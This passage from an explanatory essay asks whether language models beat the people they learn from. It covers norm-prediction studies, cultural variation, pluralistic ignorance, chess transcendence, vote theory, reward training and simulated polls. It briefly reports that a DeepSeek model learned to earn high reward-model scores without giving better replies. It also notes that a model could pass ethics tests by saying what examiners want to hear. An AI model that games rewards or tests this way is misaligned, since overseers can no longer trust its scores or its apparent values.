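The score combines "consensus", which is how often a respondent's own answer matches the majority's, with "awareness", which is how often the respondent correctly predicts the majority's answer. The final score is their geometric mean, the square root of the product. A model that predicted the majority perfectly but disagreed with it on 36% of the statements would get √(0.64 × 1), or 80%, which is less than Mixtral's 82.3%. A model therefore loses points for disagreeing with the majority, even if it always predicts the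 majority correctly. In practice this mattered less than it could have, because the models' own answers seldom differed from their predictions.

The larger difference is in what counts as correct. On a yes-or-no question, everyone in the majority gets full marks for consensus by stating their own view. In the norm study, people lost points unless their view fell exactly on the mean, which penalised nearly everyone, including those with ordinary views. Nguyen and colleagues also tested mostly older models, from the generations of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 2, so the ranking of those models is weak evidence about the models in the norm studies. It does show that whether a model is "better than most people" can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the model.

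### Beyond the United States

All the norm results above concern Americans. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) repeated the comparison in 90 societies, using 150 scenarios and ratings from 25,422 people on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. People again gave their own ratings, which makes the test easier for the models. This time the researchers left each person's rating out of the mean used to score it, which removed the small advantage people had in the American study.

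| Model | People outperformed, average over 90 societies | Lowest society | Highest society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 17% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 4% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 55% | 5% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 2% | 92% |

In the American study, GPT-5 beat 99.1% of participants, with an error of 0.81 on a scale nine points wide. In this study, its average error was 0.87 on a scale five points wide, equivalent to about 1.6 on the American scale. In at least one society, the opinions of 95% of respondents were closer to their compatriots' mean than GPT-5's prediction was.

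One reason is that the models made societies look too similar. Their estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the survey means did. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a typical scenario, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences that involve vulgarity. Whether asked in English or Arabic, no model recovered the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, which had used the same Arabic questionnaire.

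Calibration also mattered. All four models tracked the differences between scenarios within a society about equally well, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, yet the share of people they beat ranged from 46% to 82%. On average, GPT-5.4 rated behaviour 0.64 points less acceptable than respondents did, while Claude Opus 4.6 rated it 0.19 points less acceptable. Much of GPT-5.4's poor result may therefore come from a general strictness that a researcher could correct by adding a constant to its ratings.

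The human data also have a weakness, because the respondents were not nationally representative. On average, 70% of a society's sample were students. To check whether the models had been predicting the judgements of the wrong population, Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, but this hardly improved its ability to tell strict societies from lenient ones.

### Why people misjudge their own group

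People are bad at estimating what a group believes, even though they have lived among its members. Psychologists describe two common patterns in these second-order beliefs.

In false consensus, people who hold a view think it is more common than others do. Some of this is reasonable. Someone who knew only their own opinion would have one piece of evidence about what a town's residents think, and should lean towards it. It becomes a mistake when people give their own view too much weight, or forget that their friends resemble them. Amin and colleagues give the example of an older person guessing how young people would judge the slang word "slay". This person may know few young people, and may also hear the word as violent when young people mean it as praise. Both errors then push the estimate in the same direction.

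In pluralistic ignorance, most people hold a view but believe that most others don't. Each person keeps quiet because they expect disagreement, and the silence makes the view look rare.

False consensus and pluralistic ignorance can occur together. Suppose 70% of a town's residents would pay towards a new park. Those who would pay guess, on average, that 50% of residents would, and those who wouldn't pay guess 27%. The difference between the two guesses is false consensus, since each group leans towards its own answer. The average guess across all residents is about 43%, and the large gap between that and the true 70% is pluralistic ignorance.

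Opinion about climate change follows this pattern on a very large scale. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) used a survey of 129,902 people in 125 countries. Worldwide, 69% were willing to give 1% of their income to fight global warming, but people believed that only 43% were. The gap averaged 28.7 percentage points across countries. Most of these errors are in the same direction, so they don't cancel as people's errors about manners did.

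In countries where more people were willing to pay, people also gave higher estimates of others' willingness. Powdthavee and Geiger interpret this as people projecting their own attitudes onto others, with a downward bias. But the data are national averages, and would look much the same if people had noticed how willing their neighbours were and then guessed too low.

### Predicting what people wrongly believe

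Powdthavee and Geiger then asked four models to predict the mistaken belief. The prompt stressed that the model should estimate how willing people in a country thought others were, not how willing people actually were. Given only the name of the country, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 7.6 percentage points on average, Llama 4 Maverick by 8.1, GPT-4o mini by 9.0 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 13.0.

When the researchers also supplied the country's actual willingness, the errors of Claude and Llama fell to about 5.4 points, while GPT-4o mini's rose to 13.8 and Gemini's to 14.9. GPT-4o mini and Gemini gave the new figure too much weight and predicted that people's beliefs were much closer to the truth than they were, whereas Claude and Llama in effect allowed for pluralistic ignorance.

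The models may have recalled the survey instead of predicting its results, which came out in early 2024, before the training data of three of the four models ended. Recall seems less likely because the national gaps appeared only in a figure and on an interactive website, and because the errors hardly changed when the researchers attached one country's data to another country's name, but the researchers don't rule it out. All four models were less accurate for poorer countries and for countries where fewer people use the internet.

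Powdthavee and Geiger compared the models with simple statistical formulas that predict the belief from a country's wealth, education, actual willingness and a few other figures. On countries held back for testing, Claude's average error was 4.60 points, compared with 4.79 and 4.66 for the two formulas. The formulas had an advantage, because the researchers had fitted them to the measured beliefs of the other countries, while the models' prompts contained none. Even so, a weighted sum of a few national statistics, which is no more intelligent than Galton's pile of entry cards, did about as well as the best model.

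No one had asked respondents to guess what other respondents had guessed, so the study could not compare the models with individual people and can't show that models beat people at this task. It is relevant to the first premise because it separates two meanings of "what a group thinks".

### What is left of the two premises

The first premise holds if someone specifies the question and the group. The share of a country's people who are willing to pay for climate action differs by nearly 30 points from the share they believe are willing, so a model could predict only one of the two correctly. The group also has to be the one the researchers measured. In the norm study, "the United States" meant 555 people who had signed up to a research website, so a model's distance from their mean is not quite its distance from the mean of all Americans.

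The second premise is true in a narrower form. For everyday norms in the United States, and for how offensive broad groups of Americans find online comments, good models estimate the group's average judgement better than the average person does, even when that person is trying to estimate the same thing. The claim that models beat nearly everyone comes from comparing them with people who were giving their own opinions, not estimating the group's. In some societies, models do worse than people even in that comparison. Where a researcher can get a few dozen direct answers from the group, those are a better guide to its judgement than either a model or a single member.

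A system can also predict a group's norms well without following them. Häggström argues that an earlier blog post by three of the norm researchers failed to distinguish clearly between knowing norms and being inclined to follow them. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares ethics tests for AI to the examinations of imperial China. Officials were promoted for writing convincing essays about Confucian ethics, which a candidate could do by working out what the examiners wanted to hear.

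## How a model can do better than everyone it learned from

The third premise of the argument for a distinct intelligence is that if a system beats every member of a group at a cognitive task, it is more than an average of them. This premise is weakened by the fact that averages can be better than people expect. The mean of the guesses about Galton's ox tied with the winning guess, and a model that only imitates people can beat all of them for a similar reason. Models can also reach answers that none of their sources had, which is harder to explain by averaging.

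### Why a perfect imitator cannot win

In their chess study, Zhang and colleagues use the word transcendence for a model that performs better than the best of the people it learned to imitate. The formal definition needs a way to score answers. Let r(x, y) be the reward for giving answer y to question x, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let R(f) be the average reward that a source f earns over a set of test questions. A model f̂ trained on the sources f₁ to f_k transcends them when

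R(f̂) > max[R(f₁), R(f₂), …, R(f_k)]

To meet the definition, a model must outscore its best source, not just the typical one, because the right-hand side is the best source's score. The definition also applies only where some answers score higher than others. A chess position has better and worse moves, and a forecast of a group's mean rating can be close or far off, but nobody can score a person's own feelings about kissing at the movies.

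Suppose that the model imitates its sources perfectly, and that every source is equally likely to have answered every question. The model's probabilities then equal the mixture f̄. To find its expected reward on a question, multiply the probability of each answer by the reward for that answer and add up the results. This calculation is linear, meaning that averaging the distributions first and scoring the result gives the same number as scoring each distribution and averaging the scores. So, over all the test questions,

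R(f̄) = (1/k) × [R(f₁) + R(f₂) + … + R(f_k)]

The right-hand side is the mean of the sources' scores, and a mean can't be larger than the largest number in it. A perfect imitator can therefore match its best source if all the sources are equally good, but it can't do better.

### Turning the mixture into a vote

The proof no longer applies when the temperature is near 0. The model then always gives the most common answer, as if its sources had voted, instead of giving each answer as often as the sources did.

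Suppose every question has four possible answers, and each source gives the right answer 40% of the time and each wrong answer 20% of the time. The mixture is also right 40% of the time, but its most likely answer is always the right one. The second column of the table shows how the model's accuracy rises as the temperature falls.

| Temperature | Accuracy when errors are spread evenly | Accuracy when 45% share one wrong answer |
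|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 24% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues prove that the temperature doesn't have to be exactly 0. The model transcends its sources at every temperature below some threshold above 0 if and only if the mode earns more than the best source.

They also prove that a model can do better than a single person it learned from. Suppose someone knows the answer 20% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four options at random. Lucky guesses add another 20%, so this person is right 40% of the time and gives each wrong answer 20% of the time, as in the example. A model that learns from this person's answers and always gives the most common one will always be right. This only works if the person guesses anew each time. If they make the same mistake every time they answer a question, the model will learn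 that mistake.

Specialists can produce the same numbers. Suppose each of five people is always right in a different field and guesses in the other four. On any question, one specialist is right and the other four each have a 25% chance, which again gives 40% for the right answer and 20% for each wrong one. The vote is right in all five fields, although each specialist is right on only 40% of questions overall. Nobody has to identify the specialist, because the others' guesses cancel out.

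### When the errors agree

Now suppose the question is which city is the capital of Australia. Of the people who have written about it, 40% say Canberra, 45% say Sydney, and the rest are evenly split between Melbourne and Perth. A randomly chosen writer is right as often as before, but the most common answer is now wrong. The last column of the table shows that lowering the temperature helps slightly at first, by making Melbourne and Perth less likely, but eventually makes the model always answer Sydney.

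The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the basic theory of such votes in 1785. In his jury theorem, an odd number n of voters choose between two options, and each voter independently has a probability p of being right. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, m) × p^m × (1 − p)^(n−m), summed over every m greater than n/2

where m is the number of voters who are right and C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m voters out of n. If p is above one half, P rises towards 1 as the number of voters grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with 3 voters, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. If p is below one half, P falls towards 0. With more than two options, the right answer needs only to be more probable than each wrong one, which is why 40% was enough in the example with four.

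The theorem requires independence, meaning that one voter's mistake on a question doesn't change the chance that the next voter makes one too. Suppose voters answer a set of yes-or-no questions, half of them easy and half misleading. Each voter is right 80% of the time on the easy questions and 40% of the time on the misleading ones, or 60% overall. A very large crowd deciding by majority gets nearly every easy question right and nearly every misleading one wrong, so it scores about 50%, which is worse than its average member. The correlation that causes this is mild. If one voter is wrong about a randomly chosen question, the chance that the next is wrong rises from 40% to 50%.

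A vote is riskier than a mean because it can be less accurate than the average voter. The diversity prediction theorem rules this out for a mean, whose squared error is never greater than the average squared error of the individual guesses.

Writers copy one another and share misconceptions, so errors in training text are often correlated. In most countries, for instance, people are too pessimistic about their compatriots' attitudes to climate action. A model that always repeated the majority view would be too pessimistic as well, and its answers would not show that anyone disagreed.

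### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess because players have ratings that measure their skill, with higher numbers for stronger players. From about a billion games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023, they trained small models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in a game's written notation, without access to a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

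To rate a model, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three strength levels of Stockfish, a chess program. The model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A chess player rated 500 points above an opponent should win roughly 95% of the points. At high temperatures the advantage disappeared, as the theory predicts.

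The researchers also looked at where the improvement came from. In positions from 100 games by the weakest model, they compared the moves it made at a temperature of 0.001 with the moves it would have drawn at a temperature of 1, and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. The lower temperature raised that chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea of a vote, because weak players often play sensibly until they make one blunder, and if they blunder in different ways, the sensible move gets the most votes. The model was still far from expert play, choosing the move Stockfish rated best 30% of the time at the low temperature, up from 23% at the higher one.

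The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues think its training games were too uniform. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, these players varied their moves less than those rated up to 1300, who varied theirs less than those rated up to 1000. On this account, a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000 isn't just random slips. The stronger players more often make the same mistakes as each other, and a vote can't remove shared mistakes.

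This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. Varied moves do not guarantee independent errors, since players can differ over two good moves in one position and all make the same bad move in another. It is also suspicious that both successful models stopped near 1500, because a limit on what such a small model can learn without seeing a board would produce the same pattern. Training a larger model on the same games would help distinguish the two explanations.

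The comparison with voting is also slightly inexact, because the models write a move one character at a time. Suppose 35% of players would move a pawn to e4, 25% would make one knight move and 20% another. Knight moves begin with N in chess notation, so N is the most probable first character, at 45% or more. At a temperature near 0, the model moves a knight, although the pawn move is the most popular choice. Chatbots that write one token at a time can miss the most popular answer in the same way.

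### Three mechanisms in an artificial world

Real people's knowledge is hard to measure, so Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented a world in which they controlled who knew what. It has about 25,000 fictional people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts, such as "Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss." The researchers took the structure of the links from real data but had a language model make up the names, so that no model could have read the facts before.

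The sources were simulated writers, each with its own, partly wrong copy of the facts. The researchers trained a language model on paragraphs these writers produced about the entities, then asked it to complete sentences about the facts. The researchers distinguish three ways such a model can do better than its sources, which they call denoising, selection and generalisation.

**Denoising** is the vote described above. Each writer knew the same percentage of the facts and, for every other fact, had a randomly chosen wrong entity of the right type. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on ten million samples of the writers' text. With 100 writers who each knew 20% of the facts, the model completed over 80% of the sentences correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single writer.

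The number of writers mattered a great deal. If there are only five and each knows 20% of the facts, about a third of the facts are unknown to all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and no vote can recover those. With 100 writers, about 20 agree on the right answer to a typical question, while the other 80 scatter their votes over many wrong ones.

**Selection.** A model can also do well when most people are wrong, if those who know a subject write more about it. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 10% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each is right half the time. If each writes 80% of the text about their own field, a model that matches the mix of their text is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time in both fields.

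This mixture beats both its sources at a temperature of 1, without a vote. It doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which assumed that every source was equally likely to answer every question. Abreu and colleagues prove that for two sources a and b, a mixture can beat both only if

average of [(reward of a − reward of b) × (share of text by a − share of text by b)] > 0

where the average is over the test questions, and the rewards and shares are those for each question. In other words, the better source on a question must tend to be the one who writes more about it. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were better at everything and also wrote more about everything, the condition would hold, but the mixture would still be worse than the lawyer.

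In the experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 fields and gave each writer a level of accuracy, s, in each field. Each writer knew 1% of the facts overall in one version and 10% in the other. When a fact came up, the writer included it with probability αs + (1 − α), where α measures how closely writers stick to what they know. If α is 1, a writer who knows nothing about a field never mentions it, while if α is 0, writers include every fact that comes up, whether or not they know the field.

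The share of writing that is correct falls quickly as α drops below 1. Suppose one writer in ten knows a field perfectly, the other nine know nothing about it, and α is 0.9. The one who knows always includes a given fact from the field, while each of the others writes about it a tenth of the time and gets it wrong, so about 53% of what people write about that fact is correct. If α is 0.8, only 36% is correct.

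The researchers tried values of α between 0.8 and 1. Accuracy rose with α, and with enough writers it became nearly perfect in both versions. The researchers intended this experiment to cover shared misconceptions, which voting can't correct. But they still created errors by swapping in wrong entities, so some of the success may have come from denoising.

**Generalisation.** In this case, no writer knows the answer. One may know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss, but neither knows who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. The model has to combine the two facts to answer.

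Each writer knew one field completely and made no errors. The researchers trained a newer model, with a billion parameters, on six million paragraphs of single facts. They also trained it on up to 80,000 joined facts whose halves came from the same field, to teach it what a joined question looks like. They then tested it on joined facts whose halves came from different fields.

| Condition | Accuracy on facts that no writer could join |
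|---|---|
| Simple shortcuts, such as naming the most common entity of the right type | 20% |
| Model trained on all 80,000 examples | 34% |
| Same, with the single facts phrased in varied ways | 37% |
| Model that first writes down the connecting entity | over 60% |

The model knew nearly all the single facts, so its failures came from not joining them. Abreu and colleagues explain why it might learn to join them, assuming that training favours compact solutions. A model can memorise each joined fact separately, or it can store only the single facts and a rule for combining them. The rule is the more compact solution once there are more joined examples than single facts.

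The experiment had 80,000 joined examples and about 54,500 single facts, so the model should have learned the rule unless the rule takes a lot of capacity to store. An accuracy of 34% suggests that the model learned the rule only in part, and that this theory leaves out something important about how models store facts. Still, accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added more joined examples, which fits the theory.

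### Which of the three is still averaging

Denoising is still averaging, in the broad sense that includes taking the most common answer. Someone with a list of the sources' answers could do it by counting them. Selection is averaging with weights that change with the question. The sources set those weights by choosing what to write about, and the answer is always one that some source gave.

Generalisation differs from averaging. Nobody in the artificial world answered the question about Glimmerhold, so there are no answers to count. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing down the connecting entity turns the problem into one of selection, because each step then requires only a fact that some writer knew. That is true of the steps, but no writer's text contains the joined answer. The model's sources did teach it to join facts, since the 80,000 examples came from them.

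So the third premise is false as it stands. A model can do better than all of its sources by counting votes, but this doesn't prove that it is a separate intelligence, just as the accuracy of Galton's cards didn't prove that they were one. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their chess models, which they say offer no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of a human expert.

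The results on everyday norms fit this picture only loosely. A model can estimate a group's mean view better than people can by reporting a statistic about the group, without voting or joining facts. But few people are likely to have written about mumbling at the movies, so the models probably had to generalise from what people say about mumbling and about cinemas. The norm studies don't measure how much of the models' success came from generalising in this way.

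### Abilities that no contributor had

Abreu and colleagues say that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills. Recent results in mathematics show that models can contribute to discoveries that no vote among their sources could have produced. According to Scott Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof a day after its release in November 2026.

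Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, guided the models' work for months. The work is therefore better evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together than of what a model can do alone. It may also owe a lot to generalisation. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports a number theorist's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

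The unit distance problem is a clearer case of a model's own contribution. The goal is to place a given number of points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. OpenAI reports that one of its general-purpose models disproved this by finding an infinite family of better arrangements, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. A vote among mathematicians would have given the wrong answer, as in the example of Australia's capital.

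Part of the explanation for such abilities is training by trial and reward, which does not aggregate anyone's views. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simple version. The Chinese company DeepSeek started with a pre-trained model and had it attempt each problem 16 times. A program checked the final answers and gave a reward for each correct one, with a second reward for using the right format. Leaving format aside, the training then made each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

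advantage = (reward − mean reward of the 16 attempts) / standard deviation of those rewards

If one attempt in 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of about −0.26. The training therefore reinforces the rare correct answer, whereas a vote might have chosen a wrong one. On a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Majority voting over the model's own answers raised accuracy to 86.7%, so removing random errors still helped after the reward training. OpenAI researchers told Scientific American that reward training and hours of computing time per problem also contributed to their model's gold-medal-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

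Researchers disagree about how far this training takes a model beyond what it could already do. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of competition-style problems that small models could solve at least once in 256 tries. Ordinary reward training lowered that share by 0.5 percentage points on average, so it mostly made the models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve. A version that added a few worked examples from a teacher, on problems at the edge of each model's ability, raised the share by 9.8 points over the original models. But even an answer that a pre-trained model gives once in 256 tries may be one that no person ever wrote.

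Reward training works best where a program can check the answer. This is possible for an opinion-modelling system, because a developer can compare its forecasts with survey results. There is no such check for whether an act is right, so the reward has to come from the judgement of a person or a model. For general requests, DeepSeek trained a second model to score how helpful replies were, using 66,000 pairs of replies that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. The company used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because it found that with more steps of these rewards, the model could learn to get high scores without giving better replies.

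## Whether a model can represent disagreement as well as the centre of opinion

Most of the successes described so far concern a single figure for a whole group, such as its mean rating or majority answer. Many users also need to know how opinions differ within the group. A political campaign, for example, has to know which voters disagree with it, how strongly and why, and even a correct average contains none of this. An opinion-modelling system that gets the average right but loses the disagreement can fairly be said to offer only an average.

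Research on this problem grew quickly in 2023. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* recounts that Argyle and colleagues described thousands of real American voters to a model, and its answers matched the voters' actual votes 90% of the time. Santurkar and colleagues then found that such methods worked much better for majority groups, especially white people, than for others.

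### Centre, spread and subgroups

Accuracy about the centre of opinion means how close a model's predicted mean, or predicted share of supporters, is to the real one. Accuracy about the spread means how well its predicted answers match the variety of the real ones, and accuracy about subgroups means how close its predictions are for each part of the population, such as the young or the religious.

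Suppose a town asks its residents to rate, from 0 to 10, a plan to close the high street to cars. Half of the residents drive. Half of the drivers give the plan a 2 and half a 6. Half of the non-drivers give it a 4 and half an 8. Model A predicts that everyone will answer 5. Model B predicts that every driver will answer 3 and every non-driver 7. Model C predicts that, in both groups, a quarter of the people will answer 2, a quarter 4, a quarter 6 and a quarter 8.

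| | Town's mean | Town's variance | Drivers' mean | Non-drivers' mean | Variance within each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Model A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Model B | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Model C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All three models get the town's mean exactly right. Model A leaves out the disagreement. Model B has nearly the right amount of disagreement, but it doubles the gap between drivers and non-drivers and leaves out the drivers who like the plan. Model C reproduces the town's spread exactly, but it would mislead a council into thinking that drivers like the plan as much as everyone else does.

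When the groups are the same size, the variance splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within the groups + variance of the group means

For the real answers this is 5 = 4 + 1, for Model B 4 = 0 + 4, and for Model C 5 = 5 + 0. A model can therefore get the total about right and still be badly wrong about where the disagreement lies.

On a yes-or-no question, the share of people who say yes determines the spread of opinion. If 60% say yes, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, regardless of who they are. A model that gets a president's overall approval right therefore also gets the overall spread right, even if it is wrong about who approves, which can only be detected by checking subgroups.

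### Simulated polls and the limits of sample size

Some of the most detailed tests come from Verasight, which sells surveys of human respondents and so has a commercial interest in showing that simulations can't replace them. But the company describes its designs at length, and in its fourth study it tried to build the strongest simulated poll it could.

For that study, Verasight drew 1,000 adult citizens from US census records. The records don't include political views, so the company used about 15,000 of its own interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits. It then asked GPT-5.4 how likely each person was to give each possible answer to 16 questions, and compared the totals with the interviews.

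| Question or group | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Party vote for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of Donald Trump | 2.1 |
| Voting for a third-party candidate | 10.1 |
| Federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |
| All 16 questions, whole population | 6.6 |
| All 16 questions, independents | 10.4 |
| All 16 questions, Republicans | 11.7 |
| All 16 questions, Democrats | 13.8 |

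The model's two best results are about as accurate as a real poll of 1,000 people. They came on questions where party, ideology and past votes account for over 95% of the variation in people's answers. The model did much worse on questions where answers depend on recent news or on trade-offs that don't follow party lines.

The errors for each party were larger than the errors for the whole population. The simulated Democrats were not left-wing enough and the simulated Republicans were not right-wing enough, so much of the error cancelled out when the two groups were combined.

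Simulating more people did not help. With 500 simulated people the average error was 6.8 points, and with 5,000 it was 6.7. The expected squared error of a poll's estimate is

bias² + s²/n

where s² is the variance of individual answers and n is the number of people. A larger n reduces only the second term. If chance in the choice of people had caused all of the error, ten times as many people would have divided it by √10, from 6.8 points to about 2.2. Nearly all of the error was therefore bias, which would remain in a simulated poll of a million people. A company that advertises the size of its simulated sample is advertising something that makes almost no difference.

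Some of this bias also came from the statistical models that assigned political traits, which missed the real distributions of those traits by 3.6 points on average. Verasight attributes the other 3.0 points to the language model, but that division is only rough because average errors on different questions don't simply add up.

On subjects other than politics, the results were worse. In the company's third study, GPT-5.2 answered 52 questions, most of them on health care, education, technology and everyday life, and the average error was 14.5 points. For some other questions, which let people choose several answers, Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* highlights options that more than 5% of people selected but the model selected less than 1% of the time. In the company's first study, the simulated respondents almost never said "don't know" to the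 question about housing and zoning, and the option that led among them trailed among real people. These models underrepresented minority views and uncertainty, and they also misplaced the centre of opinion.

### A forecast of 14 Senate races

A model may do well on an old poll because its training data included the results. To rule this out, Verasight finalized its forecasts for 14 competitive US Senate races five weeks before the November 2026 elections. For each state, it drew 1,000 simulated voters from a statistical description of the electorate, adjusted to match the 2024 election results, and asked GPT-6 Sol how likely each one was to vote for each candidate. It then compared these forecasts, and the polling averages from the same day, with the preliminary results.

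| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin, in points | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans, in points | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners predicted correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The margin is the gap between the two main parties' shares of the vote. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives extra weight to large errors. Its square equals the square of the average lean plus the variance of the errors from state to state. Correcting for the lean would have reduced the simulation's error to √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0 points, and the polls' error to about 5.1. The polls' advantage would have shrunk from 1.9 points to 0.9, but nobody knew the size of the lean before the election.

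These simulations did not beat the polls, but the test gives only a rough idea of how much worse they are, because it covered just fourteen races and errors in one election tend to go in the same direction. Some of the simulations' accuracy may have come from the 2024 results used to build the electorate rather than from the language model.

Verasight checked the subgroups by comparing the simulated voters with the CNN Voter Poll. The simulation mostly got the direction of the differences between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but understated their size. It was least accurate for young voters, independents who lean towards neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. Party and past votes reveal little about these groups, which may also be the ones a campaign most wants to understand.

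### Twins of real people

A model could give correct figures for every subgroup and still be unable to tell one member of a subgroup from another. Digital twins allow a direct test of this. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of members of a US panel by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, and compared the two on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

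Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, divided by the length of the scale. The twins scored about 75%, while random answers scored 63%. Twins that received only 14 demographic facts did about as well as those with the full profile.

The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was only about 0.2 on average. It measures whether people who answer higher than others have twins who answer higher than other twins. A correlation of 0.2 means the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people's answers.

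Accuracy and correlation can differ this much because a twin that gives a typical answer can be close to nearly everyone. On a measure of how much people feel they lack control, the full profile made the twins much better at distinguishing between people, raising the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, but accuracy rose only from 89% to 91%.

The full profile did not improve estimates of the population's average answer. Those estimates were off by 0.35 standard deviations on average, about the same error as from averaging the answers of eight to ten real people. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

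Some of this uniformity is unavoidable. When little can be predicted about each person, keeping every prediction close to the average minimises squared error. If predictions correlate at 0.2 with the real answers, the most accurate ones have only a fifth of the real standard deviation. A collection of best guesses about individuals is therefore too uniform to stand in for a population. Adding random variation would make it more realistic as a population but make each guess worse, so a vendor can't provide twins that are both the best possible predictions of individuals and a realistic public.

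The correlation is also low partly because people are hard to predict. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning program on the same profiles. For each new question, it needed real answers from about 180 people to match the twins, which had seen none. Even with answers from 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. So the twins got a useful amount out of the profiles, but the profiles seem to contain only limited information about how people will answer a new question.

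But some of the twins' errors were in a consistent direction. Their answers showed more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than their human counterparts' answers did, and they got every question with a correct answer right. Peng and colleagues suggest that the underlying model pulls every twin's answers towards those the model typically gives. The twins were less accurate on political questions than on most others, and more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

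### Party stereotypes

A model can also get a group's answers roughly right for the wrong reasons. In a draft paper, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) gave a range of models the profiles of people who had taken the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey, and asked whether each person would support or oppose 30 policies. The researchers then fitted equations that predict support from traits such as party, race and age, once to the real answers and once to each model's answers. The models' answers depended heavily on party, and there was much less evidence that the models used other traits accurately.

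The best model, Claude 3 Haiku, predicted 72% of individual answers correctly. Always guessing the majority's answer would have been right about 57% of the time, based on the paper's figures. So the models learned something from the profiles, but most of it seems to have come from party affiliation.

A model's error for a whole sample can be much smaller than its errors for the groups within it. Over the 30 policies, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average error was 10.3 points for the whole sample, but 17.6 for Democrats, 16.7 for independents and 29.5 for Republicans. Weighted by group size, the three errors average about 21 points, so combining the parties removed roughly half of the error. Every model the researchers compared in this way had a larger typical error for Republicans than for Democrats.

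Shor and colleagues also conclude that accuracy falls sharply for rare groups, but their figures don't support their example of Black Republicans. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average error was 26.9 points for Black Republicans, slightly less than for Republicans in general. The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, so some of the measured error is chance variation. The larger problem in these data is that the model represents Republicans' views poorly, whatever their race.

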